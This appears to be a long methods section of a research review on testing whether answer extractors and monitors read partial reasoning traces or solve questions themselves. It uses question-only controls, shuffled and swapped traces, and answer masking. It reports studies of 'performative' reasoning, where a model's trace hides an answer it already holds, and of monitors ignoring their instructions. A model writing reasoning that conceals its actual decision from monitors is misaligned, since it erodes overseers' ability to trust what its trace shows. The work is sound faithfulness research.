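If accuracy rises as an extractor sees more of the trace, the rise is much easier to interpret when question-only accuracy is near zero. Garcia gave a model increasingly long beginnings of correct solutions to 100 GSM8K problems. The model got 2 percent right with no steps, 5 percent with one, 27 percent with two, 53 percent with three, 77 percent with four, and 99 percent with the complete solution. That is a gain over the question-only score of 3 points after one step and 75 after four. The model may have inferred some of these answers from partial work, but it could have produced few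 of them from the question alone.

### Reasoning Theater

The curves in *Reasoning Theater* start much higher. Boppana and colleagues tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two four-option multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions need little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, with 198 questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

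They tried to predict each reasoner's final answer from partial traces in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the reasoner's internal activations, gave a probability for each option.
- Forced answering gave the reasoner's own probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the options and the partial trace, and could reply "N/A".

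On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU-Redux "performative" because the reasoner could already give its final answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out.

To measure this, they divided each trace into 20 equal parts, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes. A difference near zero means the two methods improved at about the same rate.

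| Reasoner and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the tests is dramatic for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the value on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the value on MMLU-Redux.

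Boppana and colleagues interpret the slopes as information gained per step, but the numbers depend heavily on where each curve starts. A method's average slope over the whole trace is its final accuracy minus its starting accuracy. If forced answering and the monitor finish at the same accuracy, their average slopes differ by the gap between their starting accuracies. Under that assumption, the 0.505 for DeepSeek-R1 means that forced answering began roughly 50 points ahead of the monitor. At that point the reasoner had written almost nothing, so forced answering was close to a question-only reader.

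The starting accuracy on GPQA-Diamond may also be higher than the "around chance" that Boppana and colleagues describe. They report that the probe and forced answering were both wrong on 40 percent of DeepSeek-R1's questions at the start of the trace. Two independent random guessers would both be wrong on 56 percent of four-option questions. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have had some idea of the answers to the harder questions too.

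The effect also depends on the size of the reasoner. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test with smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while for the full model it was accurate almost immediately. In their summary for the interpretability company Goodfire, they suggest that larger models have probably memorised the answers or can recall them easily. A question-only reader measures this same ability.

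### What an early match says about the reasoner

A question-only match is evidence about the model that produced it. If DeepSeek-R1 matched its own final answers on 80 percent of questions with no trace, it could usually have given those answers without reasoning. If Gemini, as the extractor, matched them equally often from the question alone and then scored 80 percent on partial traces, that entire score could come from Gemini solving the questions itself.

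This distinction supports part of the argument in *Reasoning Theater*. Forced answering used the reasoner itself, so its early success on MMLU-Redux is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 had an answer available before it wrote much. The probe also did better than chance while DeepSeek-R1 was still processing the question. These results shouldn't be dismissed as leakage from another model, but they reflect what the reasoner could do with the question, so they don't show that either method read anything from the trace.

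The monitor's low early scores on MMLU-Redux are also reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Flash can surely answer many of these questions itself, so if it had ignored its instructions, it would probably have matched DeepSeek-R1 from the start. The instruction not to solve the question and the "N/A" option seem to have worked while there was little of the trace to read. They may work less well later. Once the trace contains a remark that option B "seems plausible", the monitor could treat that remark as an answer, and its own knowledge may influence whether it does. A question-only run cannot detect this kind of leakage, because it occurs only when the monitor has some of the trace to read.

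The starting gap between forced answering and the monitor is also weak evidence that the trace conceals anything, because no reader of the text could know the reasoner's answer before the reasoner has written a word. A gap is stronger evidence later in the trace, when the reasoner has had space to state a preference and hasn't. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90 percent confident of the final answer from the beginning. The model nevertheless wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

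An early answer can change later in the trace. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code and initially leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. A question-by-question comparison would identify this as a case where the reasoning changed the answer, but an average over all the questions would hide it.

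For 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent from the start. These traces also had fewer moments of backtracking, realisation or reconsideration, with 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in the others. This difference fits with the early predictions, and it means the text gave some indication of how certain the reasoner was even where the final answer was available early.

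### Forced answers in open-ended forecasting

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a question-only test on open-ended questions, where answers rarely match by chance. The study used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. The model answered each question ten times after reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning block.

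The answer given without reasoning matched the most common answer given with reasoning 67 percent of the time on the main test questions, and 64 and 56 percent of the time on two other sets. The study concludes that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins".

Reasoning changed the usual answer on about 100 of the 302 questions, but it raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points, or about six more correct answers. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. Average accuracy alone would have hidden these changes and suggested an even stronger conclusion.

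Wrong answers provide some of the best evidence for the study's conclusion. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4 percent of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72 percent.

The 67 percent figure needs a benchmark, because reasoned answers don't always agree with one another. For a smaller 8-billion-parameter forecaster, the share of reasoned answers that matched the most common one ranged from 66 percent at the lowest sampling temperature to 30 percent at the highest. Random variation, rather than reasoning, therefore probably explains some of the mismatches in the main test. Researchers can check this by splitting the ten reasoned answers into two groups of five and measuring how often the two groups have the same most common answer. If they agreed on only 80 percent of questions, a match of 67 percent would look much more impressive.

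"Question-only" also has to mean the question plus any news articles in the prompt, since most of the prompts included them. The smaller forecaster was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer and on 26 to 33 percent when they did not. A forced answer may therefore come from the articles rather than from the model's own knowledge. Both conditions should include the articles, because if they were removed along with the trace, it would be impossible to tell which had mattered.

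The control can also be useful on its own. The study used the spread of answers from a single pass without reasoning to decide which questions needed reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47 percent with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Hidden questions and visible options

An extractor can sometimes find the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a school science test on which random guessing would get about 25 percent.

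Some of this success came from crude cues. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a kitchen item that was also correct, this trick stopped working.

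More often, the models used real knowledge, recalling facts, ruling out false statements or trying to work out what the question had been. Balepur and colleagues compared the questions guessed in three models' traces with the real ones. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time when the model chose the correct option and 9 percent of the time when it chose a wrong one. An extractor that can reconstruct a hidden question from its options can then solve it, so hiding the question reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

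When the question was hidden, letting the models reason before answering significantly improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. A short token limit therefore does little to prevent this kind of guessing.

When an extractor is given only the options and the trace, the right control is the same extractor given only the options. If the control matches the reasoner's final answer on 50 percent of questions, a score of 60 percent with partial traces is a lift of 10 points, even though the extractor is never given the questions.

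Open-ended questions are much safer. If the extractor sees neither the question nor any options, an empty trace gives it nothing to solve, and its match rate should be close to zero unless the answers are often "yes", "no" or a small whole number. The remaining risk is that the trace repeats the question. Researchers can test for this by giving the extractor only the opening sentences that restate the problem. If it answers correctly from these, it has solved the problem itself, even though everything it used came from the trace.

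### Why a match does not prove that the extractor ignored the trace

An extractor may be able to solve a question and still read the answer from the trace. If an extractor correctly reads the answer from every trace but would also match the reasoner on 73 percent of questions without a trace, its lift is only 27 points. Lift is best understood as the improvement due to the trace, which can be much smaller than the share of answers the extractor read from it.

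Balepur and colleagues similarly argue that a model that can do well from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so they must have used it at least some of the time.

The questions on which the extractor's own answer differs from the target are more informative. Suppose a set of 1,000 has 270 of these. With the trace, the extractor switches to the target on 250 of them, repeats its own answer on 8 and gives some other answer on 12. This result would be hard to explain if the extractor were ignoring the trace. If it repeated its own answer on 200 of them instead, leakage would be the obvious explanation.

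These 270 questions may not be typical, since they probably include many that are hard for the extractor. The extractor may follow the trace on hard questions but solve easy ones itself. Researchers can create a disagreement on an easy question by editing the trace, as in the change from 84 pencils to 74.

### The cost of removing solvable questions

Some researchers, including Scalena and colleagues, respond to leakage by dropping every question that the model can answer without a trace. This makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but they then apply to a harder set of questions, whose traces are likely to be longer and to contain more mistakes. In a study of how soon models settle on an answer, the filter also removes many of the questions on which early answers are most likely. Using it in *Reasoning Theater* would discard much of the behaviour that Boppana and colleagues wanted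 to explain.

The filter also misses some questions that the extractor can answer without the trace. Suppose an extractor has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If researchers try each question once and drop those it gets right, about 50 will remain. The extractor will get about half of these right on the next attempt, because its chance on each question is still 50%. Researchers therefore need to measure question-only performance again, with new samples, on the questions that remain.

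The filter should use the same target as the measurement. If the target is the reasoner's final answer, dropping only the questions that the extractor answers correctly leaves in those where it makes the same mistake as the reasoner, and these would still count as successful readings.

Researchers should describe their filtering clearly, because it can affect question-only scores. Garcia gives conflicting accounts of how the 60 Hard-v3 problems were chosen. A footnote describes them as the problems with question-only accuracy below 50 percent over three runs, but an appendix says that problems were not filtered by accuracy. If the footnote is right, Garcia's selection partly explains the low question-only scores.

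It is usually better to keep all the questions and group them by whether the question-only reader never, sometimes or always matched the target. A large lift in the "never" group shows that the trace can supply answers the extractor did not find from the question alone. In the "always" group, the lift cannot be above zero however well the extractor reads the trace, so those questions need a different control.

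## Shuffled traces and traces from other problems or other runs

If an extractor always answers a question correctly without a trace, researchers can still test it on that question by replacing the trace with a different text. The replacement should affect the extractor's answer if it reads the trace, but not if it solves the question itself.

| Text given instead of the trace | What it keeps | What it breaks |
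|---|---|---|
| The trace with its sentences shuffled | Every sentence, including any stated answer | The order of the argument, and which of several candidate answers came last |
| The trace with short word blocks shuffled | Short phrases such as "leaves 15" | Whole sentences |
| The trace with single words shuffled | The vocabulary, and how often each word occurs | All phrases |
| A passage of the same length on the same topic | Topic and length | All reasoning about the question |
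| A trace from another question | Length and the style of reasoning | Any connection with the question |
| A trace from another run on the same question that reached a different answer | The question, the topic, the style and much of the vocabulary | The answer that the reasoning favours |

Researchers shuffle a trace or replace it with unrelated text to remove information from the extractor, then check whether the match rate falls. When they instead use a trace from a run that reached a different answer, the extractor gets equally usable information that supports that other answer, so they check whether the extractor's answer changes.

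### How much of the benefit depends on order

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, measured how much of a trace's benefit remains after different degrees of shuffling. One model wrote a complete trace for each question. Wang and Wei then placed that trace in the context of a second model, sometimes another copy of the first, and asked that model for the final answer. They used eight model pairs from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1,500 examples per condition on the multiple-choice tests.

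They split the trace into consecutive blocks of *n* words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the word order within each one. The table shows one pair's results on MMLU-Pro and on MATH-Hard, a set of open-ended competition problems. The share is the gain over having no trace, divided by the full trace's gain.

| Text given with the question | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Share of the gain (%) | MATH-Hard accuracy (%) | Share of the gain (%) |
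|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Words shuffled | 69.6 | 57 | 36.8 | 41 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 | 83 | 57.3 | 75 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 98 | 70.8 | 98 |
| Full trace | 84.2 | 100 | 72.3 | 100 |

Sentence order made almost no difference on either test. Word-shuffled traces helped less on the open-ended problems. Wang and Wei suggest that the useful evidence in those problems may be a combination of quantities and operators, which shuffling the words breaks up.

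They summarise the effect of block size with a gap-recovery score:

GR(*n*) = (Acc(*n*) − Acc(words)) / (Acc(sentences) − Acc(words)).

Acc(*n*) is the accuracy with *n*-word blocks, and the other two terms are the accuracies with shuffled words and shuffled sentences. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, this gives (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or 0.63. The smallest block size to reach 0.5 was two or three words for every pair on MMLU-Pro. On MATH-Hard, it was three words for four pairs and five words for the other four.

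Gap recovery cannot detect leakage because its formula does not include accuracy without a trace. An extractor that gains 34 points from the trace and one that gains 3 could both score 0.63. To detect leakage, researchers need to compare each shuffled condition with the question-only reader.

Another comparison in the same results is more informative about leakage. Two of the pairs each scored 28 percent on MMLU-Pro with no trace, so they probably share an extractor. With full traces, one pair scored 62.2 percent and the other 82.9 percent. If the extractor is the same, its own ability can't explain the difference of almost 21 points, which must come from the two writers' traces.

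### Why surviving a shuffle is not evidence of leakage

A shuffled trace can still contain the answer, so the small drop from 84.2 to 83.5 percent does not by itself show that the extractor was ignoring the trace. Shuffling the words of "Seven boxes hold 84 pencils. The pupils take 69. That leaves 15" might give "pupils 15 hold That 84 take Seven pencils leaves boxes 69 The". Given a question about how many pencils are left, an extractor can pick out 15, or subtract 69 from 84 to check.

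*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where we can rule out that the model solved the problem itself. Three models read their own complete traces, damaged in various ways, and had to answer immediately after the words "Thus, the answer is". The AIME results cover 30 problems with ten traces each.

| Text given with the question | AIME: OLMo 32B | AIME: GPT-OSS 120B | AIME: DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPQA: OLMo 32B | GPQA: GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
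|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 47.5 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 44.4 | 56.1 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Original trace | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 58.1 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 got none of the AIME problems right when given no trace and 89.7 percent right when given a trace's words in shuffled order, so it must have got those answers from the words. GPT-OSS still got 91.3 percent right when Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of the trace and hid the question. One of the traces they print states its answer, 70, seven times, so the answer can easily survive shuffling.

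The models scored 36 to 47 percent on GPQA with no trace, so only their gains over those scores can be attributed to the trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 69.7 percent with shuffled words, a gain of about 23 points, compared with 32 for the original trace. Chen and colleagues argue that forcing an immediate answer makes all the measured accuracy attributable to the trace, which is nearly true on AIME but not on GPQA.

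It was necessary to force the models to answer immediately. When they were given no trace but could write freely before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3 percent of the AIME problems and OLMo solved 28.3 percent.

For the random-word condition, Chen and colleagues say they replaced each word with one sampled from "the word-frequency distribution of the reasoning chain". If they sampled from the same trace, the result would contain the answer about as often as a word shuffle does, and the AIME scores should have been far above 3 percent. The scores make more sense if the words were sampled from all the traces combined. In that case, the condition is closer to a trace from another problem than to a shuffled trace.

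Their claim that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point in all three domains is also too strong. On CodeElo, a set of programming problems, it lowered OLMo's score from 55.9 to 46.3 percent and GPT-OSS's from 50.3 to 43.4. Shuffling lines leaves a short answer like "70" intact, but it can break a program, whose lines must stay in order. With all the words shuffled, OLMo scored 0.25 percent on CodeElo, compared with 7.6 percent when it had no trace.

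If shuffling a trace lowers the match rate, the extractor was using the order of the text, so it was reading the trace. If the match rate does not fall, the extractor may have solved the question itself or found the answer among the shuffled words.

Both studies used complete traces, in which the reasoner has usually settled on one answer. Order should matter more in partial traces, where the reasoner may have proposed 5, rejected it and moved on to 15. Shuffling the sentences hides which number replaced the other, so the test is most informative at cuts where the trace has mentioned more than one candidate answer.

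Chen and colleagues also tried to mislead GPT-OSS by inserting the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into the AIME traces up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3 percent. GPT-OSS could solve only 4 percent of these problems alone, so it was reading the rest of the trace and discounting the inserted sentence. With an extractor that could solve the problems itself, the same result could look like leakage. Chen and colleagues think the numerical structure of the trace kept the model to the correct answer. The inserted sentence may also have been easy to ignore because it was out of place and identical each time. A fair test of whether an extractor follows the trace needs a text whose reasoning supports the other answer from beginning to end.

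### A passage on the same topic

An extractor might do better with a trace just because the trace adds relevant vocabulary, or because a longer prompt gives the model more to process. To test this, Wang and Wei used a keyword search to find Wikipedia passages that matched each trace in topic and approximate length. These passages gave gains close to zero, so topic words and extra length can't account for the 20 points that shuffled traces added on MMLU-Pro.

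To test whether models can read shuffled text in general, they also left out the trace and shuffled the question itself. The model needed much larger blocks to recover the question's meaning. Tolerance of shuffling seems to come from how traces are written, since they tend to put the useful content into short phrases.

Despite the Wikipedia result, text other than reasoning can also help. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with those paragraphs in the prompt. When they replaced the trace with a summary of the same length, made up of the sentences containing the needed facts, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original on one dataset and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on the other. A topical passage is therefore a good control only if it leaves out what the question asks for, so researchers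 should at least search the passages for the answer.

### A trace from another question

Unlike an encyclopedia passage, a trace from another question usually ends in an answer, and this can greatly reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models traces from other questions, matched in length and checked to exclude the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the 4-billion-parameter model got 48.0 percent of answers exactly right with its own trace, 41.8 percent with no trace and 7.2 percent with a trace from another question. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two datasets, it scored 29.9, 18.2 and 1.1 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model scored only 8.7 percent on HotpotQA and 1.2 percent on MuSiQue with traces from other questions.

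The lift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. On HotpotQA, the reader scored 6.2 points higher with the 4-billion-parameter model's trace than with no trace, and 40.8 points higher than with a foreign trace. A researcher who reported only the second figure would credit the trace with 34.6 points that arise because the foreign trace lowered the reader's score. The question-only reader is the right baseline for lift, and the foreign trace is better used as a separate diagnostic.

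A fall this large is still informative, since a model that ignored the trace would have stayed near 42 percent. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why models go wrong in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted several kinds of unhelpful text into the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then let them continue on mathematics, science and programming problems. Although the models could start again, they all did worse than with nothing inserted. Traces from other questions were among the most harmful insertions, and the models tended to continue the unrelated reasoning.

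When asked, the models could usually tell that such a trace was irrelevant, but recognising a foreign trace evidently does not stop a model from following it. Larger models were no better, and sometimes worse, at recovering from a short irrelevant opening, so a researcher can't assume that a stronger extractor will ignore foreign text.

Yang and colleagues also found extractor leakage in the recognition task. They told the models not to solve the question, only to judge whether the supplied reasoning was helpful, but the models often solved it anyway. They had to write the opening words of each model's reasoning to keep the model on the task.

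A foreign trace can lower the score in different ways, so researchers should record which answer the extractor gives. If it reports the foreign trace's answer, it is reading the trace. If it still gives the answer it gave when shown only the question, it is probably solving the problem itself. Any other answer suggests that the foreign text confused it. A reply of "not yet determined" is reasonable and shouldn't count as a failure, because the extractor may have detected the mismatch.

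These categories work only when the two answers differ. With four options, a foreign trace will point to the correct letter about a quarter of the time by chance. Answers that are small integers also match by chance, though less often. Researchers should discard any pairing in which the answers coincide.

### Models trained on traces from other problems

A reasoner can also produce a correct answer alongside a trace unrelated to the question. To create this situation, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on artificial word problems. In one version, each training example paired a problem and its correct answer with the trace of a different problem.

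The trained model then wrote its own trace and answer for new problems. A program checked every step of each trace against the problem, and no trace passed, because the traces contained quantities from other problems. The model still correctly answered 81.7 percent of the problems that were at most as long as those it had trained on.

The model could do this because many of the problems were short. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations, but only 30 percent of those with eleven and 20 percent of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those it had trained on, it did little better than the 15 percent it would have scored by always answering zero. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 87.6 percent on the same range of problems, so the swapped traces seem to have hindered the model slightly.

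In these cases, the trace is known to contain no reasoning about the question. An extractor that matched the model's answers would have to be solving the problems from the question alone, as the model itself must have done. Scoring the extractor against the model's final answers would not reveal this.

The experiment involved no separate extractor, and its unusual training makes it weak evidence of how often ordinary reasoning models behave this way. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports similar results for models that find paths through mazes. It paired each maze with a search trace from an unrelated maze, and on one type of training data, the models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained normally.

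Training on invalid traces can still help a model, though. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on the right traces after shuffling together the tokens in the first 30 percent of sentences. These traces also failed every check, but the model trained on them solved 74.9 percent of fifteen-operation problems, compared with 24.7 percent for the model trained without traces. Proving that a trace is not a valid derivation therefore does not show that its text played no part in the answer.

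### Another run on the same question

The strictest test replaces the trace with one from another run on the same question that reached a different answer. Suppose one run on the pencil problem reaches 15, while a second miscalculates the 84 pencils as 74 and reaches 5. An extractor that reads the partial traces will report 15 for the first and 5 for the second, while one that solves the problem itself will report 15 for both.

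This is a stronger test than the others because the question never changes. A solver works from the question, so its answer may vary between attempts, but the variation won't depend on which trace it is given. Because both traces are ordinary attempts at the same problem, differences in topic, length or style can't easily explain a change of answer. The test also works on questions that the extractor can always solve.

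Yang and colleagues used something close to this design. For each question, they sampled five traces from an error-prone 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept one that led to a wrong answer. They also had another model alter each question slightly and collected traces for the altered version. The correct answer to one question, about a polynomial, is 3/56. The trace with mistakes ends in 1/9, and the trace for the altered question ends in 1/15. Because these three answers differ, an extractor's answer would show where it came from.

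But they measured only whether the final answer was correct, and they let the models continue reasoning. Both kinds of trace lowered accuracy sharply when inserted in full. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved from scratch. These results show that the inserted traces influenced the models, but they don't show how often a model adopted the answer in the trace.

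### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Li and colleagues did measure which answer the models adopted. They took questions whose supporting paragraphs contain the answer and made a second version of those paragraphs, replacing the answer throughout with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model then reasoned from each version, producing two traces for the same question with different conclusions. After checking that each version supported its own answer, they had 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which each trace stated its own version's answer and not the other's.

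They then combined each trace with the opposite version of the paragraphs. An answer that agrees with the trace shows that the model relied on the trace. An answer that agrees with the paragraphs shows that the model worked it out from the rest of the prompt, which corresponds to extractor leakage.

Li and colleagues had the models answer in one of two ways. In the first, which amounts to forced answering, they placed the trace in the model's own thinking block, closed the block and asked for a short answer. In the second, they switched thinking off and sent a separate request containing the question, the trace and then the paragraphs. The table gives the HotpotQA results. The gain from the trace comes from cases where the trace and the paragraphs agree.

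| Model | Gain from the trace, forced (points) | Gain from the trace, separate request (points) | Follows the conflicting trace, forced (%) | Follows the conflicting trace, separate request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 | 4.7 | 69.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 | 8.3 | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 72.2 | 34.0 |

For gpt-oss-20b, removing the trace led to the same 4.7-point drop with forced answering as with the separate request. A question-only control would have shown no difference between the two procedures, and the small drop would have suggested that neither relied much on the trace. In conflicts, however, forced answering usually followed the trace and the separate request rarely did. Across all the models tested with forced answering on both datasets, the answer followed the trace in 65.6 to 87.0 percent of conflicts.

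The separate request would make a poor extractor, but it wasn't designed as one. The model was told to answer the question, so it was sensible to prefer the supplied paragraphs to someone's notes. It would probably follow the trace more often if told to report which answer the trace favours. The experiment does show that the setup can strongly affect the result, even when the trace is identical.

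Much of the difference came from the order of material in the prompt. When Li and colleagues put the paragraphs before the trace in the separate request, agreement with the paragraphs on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, but only 7.2 for gpt-oss-20b. An extractor prompt should therefore put the trace after the question and any other material.

Letting the model reason again had a far larger effect. Qwen3-14B followed the trace in 72.2 percent of HotpotQA conflicts when forced to answer. When it could reason again, with the trace supplied as notes that might be outdated, the rate fell to 4.4 percent. When it was told to check the trace against the paragraphs but could not reason further, the rate was 73.6 percent.

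Agreement with the trace also depended on the direction of the swap. When the trace stated the original answer and the paragraphs had been edited, a model could agree with the trace because it already knew the fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering by separate request, agreed with the trace in 54.4 percent of these cases. When the trace stated the invented answer, which the model was unlikely to have known, it agreed in 16.1 percent. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the trace determined the answer, and averaging the two would overstate how often this happened.

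### Running the swap on partial traces

To run a same-question swap, researchers can sample the reasoner several times on each question and keep the questions on which at least two runs reach different final answers. They first need to check open-ended answers for equivalence, so that 1/2 and 0.5 don't count as a disagreement. They then give each of the two differing traces to the same extractor, under the same token limit, and record whether the extracted answer matches the supplied trace's answer, the other trace's answer, or neither. Running the extractor twice on the same trace shows how often its answer changes by chance.

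The cut must come late enough for the two runs to differ. If both have only restated the problem, an extractor has nothing to follow, so identical reports don't indicate leakage. Researchers can start by cutting each run just after the sentence that first states its eventual answer, since an extractor whose report doesn't change with the swap there is not reading even the easiest text. They can then move the cut earlier to find where the reports stop following the traces.

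In the swap, the trace that favours a wrong answer is the more informative one, as with the invented answers in Li and colleagues' experiment. However, an extractor might read "74 pencils", notice the error and report 15. When measuring the reasoner's current answer, this still counts as leakage, because the extractor read the trace but supplied its own answer.

Different runs of a strong reasoner may reach different answers on only a few questions. Traces from a weaker model can provide more cases of differing answers, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but their mistakes may be more obvious and easier for the extractor to correct. For questions that come with documents, researchers can avoid that problem by editing the source material. For a self-contained problem, they can change a number in the question, collect a trace for the altered version and give it to the extractor with the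 original question. The trace should not restate the altered number, or the extractor may detect that it belongs to a different problem.

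## Traces with the answer removed

A shuffled or swapped trace still contains its stated answers, so an extractor that passes those tests may have read only a stated answer. Masking removes every statement of the answer and keeps the rest of the trace. An extractor that still reports the answer can't have copied it, so it must have inferred it from the partial work, solved the question itself or guessed.

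### Masking a trace step by step

Researchers should mask the answer they score against, which in most studies is the reasoner's final answer. If they mask the correct answer instead, and the reasoner was heading for a wrong answer of 5, every "5" stays in the trace and the extractor can still copy it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), a study of how models use text in images, deletes the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

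Suppose a model writes this trace for a multiple-choice version of the pencil problem: "Maybe 15? Seven boxes hold 84 pencils. The pupils take 69. 84 − 69 = 15, so one full box and three loose pencils remain. The answer is 15, option B." Masking the answer takes five steps.

1. Find the first stated answer, which here is the opening guess. Partial traces that end before this point need no mask.
2. Delete the declarations, such as "The answer is 15".
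3. Delete the same answer in other forms, such as "fifteen" or "one full box and three loose pencils".
4. Delete the option's letter and wording, along with any passage that rules out all the other options.
5. Delete the final steps that yield the answer in one operation. Deleting "84 − 69 = 15" is not enough, because the 84 and the 69 are still there, so one of them has to go too.

The first four steps leave "Seven boxes hold 84 pencils. The pupils take 69." The fifth leaves only the first sentence, so the extractor must multiply and subtract using figures from the question, which is closer to solving the problem than to reading the trace. Repeating the fifth step would eventually delete the whole trace, so researchers should decide beforehand how many operations must separate the remaining text from the answer. Reporting results with and without the fifth step is useful because the difference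 shows how much the extractor relied on finishing the last calculation.

Researchers can also discard partial traces that contain the answer instead of editing them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores how useful partial traces are to other models, and gives an "answer-free" version of the score that leaves out every partial trace with a detected answer. This avoids garbled text but loses most of the traces cut off late in the reasoning. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), three language-model judges labelled the steps of long traces by function. Conclusions made up 30 percent of the steps in the late part, 2 percent in the middle and almost none at the start.

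### Exact matching and language-model judges

A program can find distinctive answers with a text search. Cheng and colleagues searched AIME traces for the correct integer as a standalone number. This is fast and repeatable, but it misses answers written as words, such as "fifteen", and flags any intermediate result that happens to equal the answer.

Searching for whole phrases reduces the false alarms. For MATH problems, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses rules that search for the known answer in typical ways of announcing it. A box around the final answer accounted for 46.8 percent of matches and one other rule for 27.2 percent. The remaining rules covered wordings such as "the answer should be 104". These percentages include only answers the rules found, so they don't measure how many the rules missed.

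A language-model judge can recognise answers in unexpected forms. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge hints, and includes the full prompt. The prompt describes the judge as "a strict grader whose job is to detect answer leakage" and tells it to answer "no" if the hint gives only methods, reformulations or "partial setups". The judge doesn't see the problem, so it has little to solve. The paper uses a judge instead of exact matching because short answers often match unrelated text.

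This judge flagged 0.44 percent of hints, and at least one hint for 3 percent of problems. Rates for reasoning traces would be far higher, because the model that wrote the hints had instructions not to reveal the answer. The prompt also needs some changes before researchers can use it for masking:

- The judge should see one sentence at a time, with the sentence before it for context.
- It should copy out the words that give the answer, so that a program can delete them.
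- It needs a separate question about one-operation steps, because "84 − 69" counts as a partial setup and gets a "no".
- In multiple choice, it needs the list of options.

Researchers can then run the judge again on the edited trace until it finds nothing more.

A judge designed to time the first stated answer may be too strict for masking. On MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, Cheng and colleagues' judge counted an answer only when the trace gave all of it in one continuous statement. This rule suits timing because it avoids dating the answer too early. If used for masking, it would leave most of a logic-puzzle solution in the trace, since a trace can fill in the grid one field at a time. Their second ZebraLogic judge, which recorded when each field first became correct, is the better model for masking.

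### Checking for missed answers

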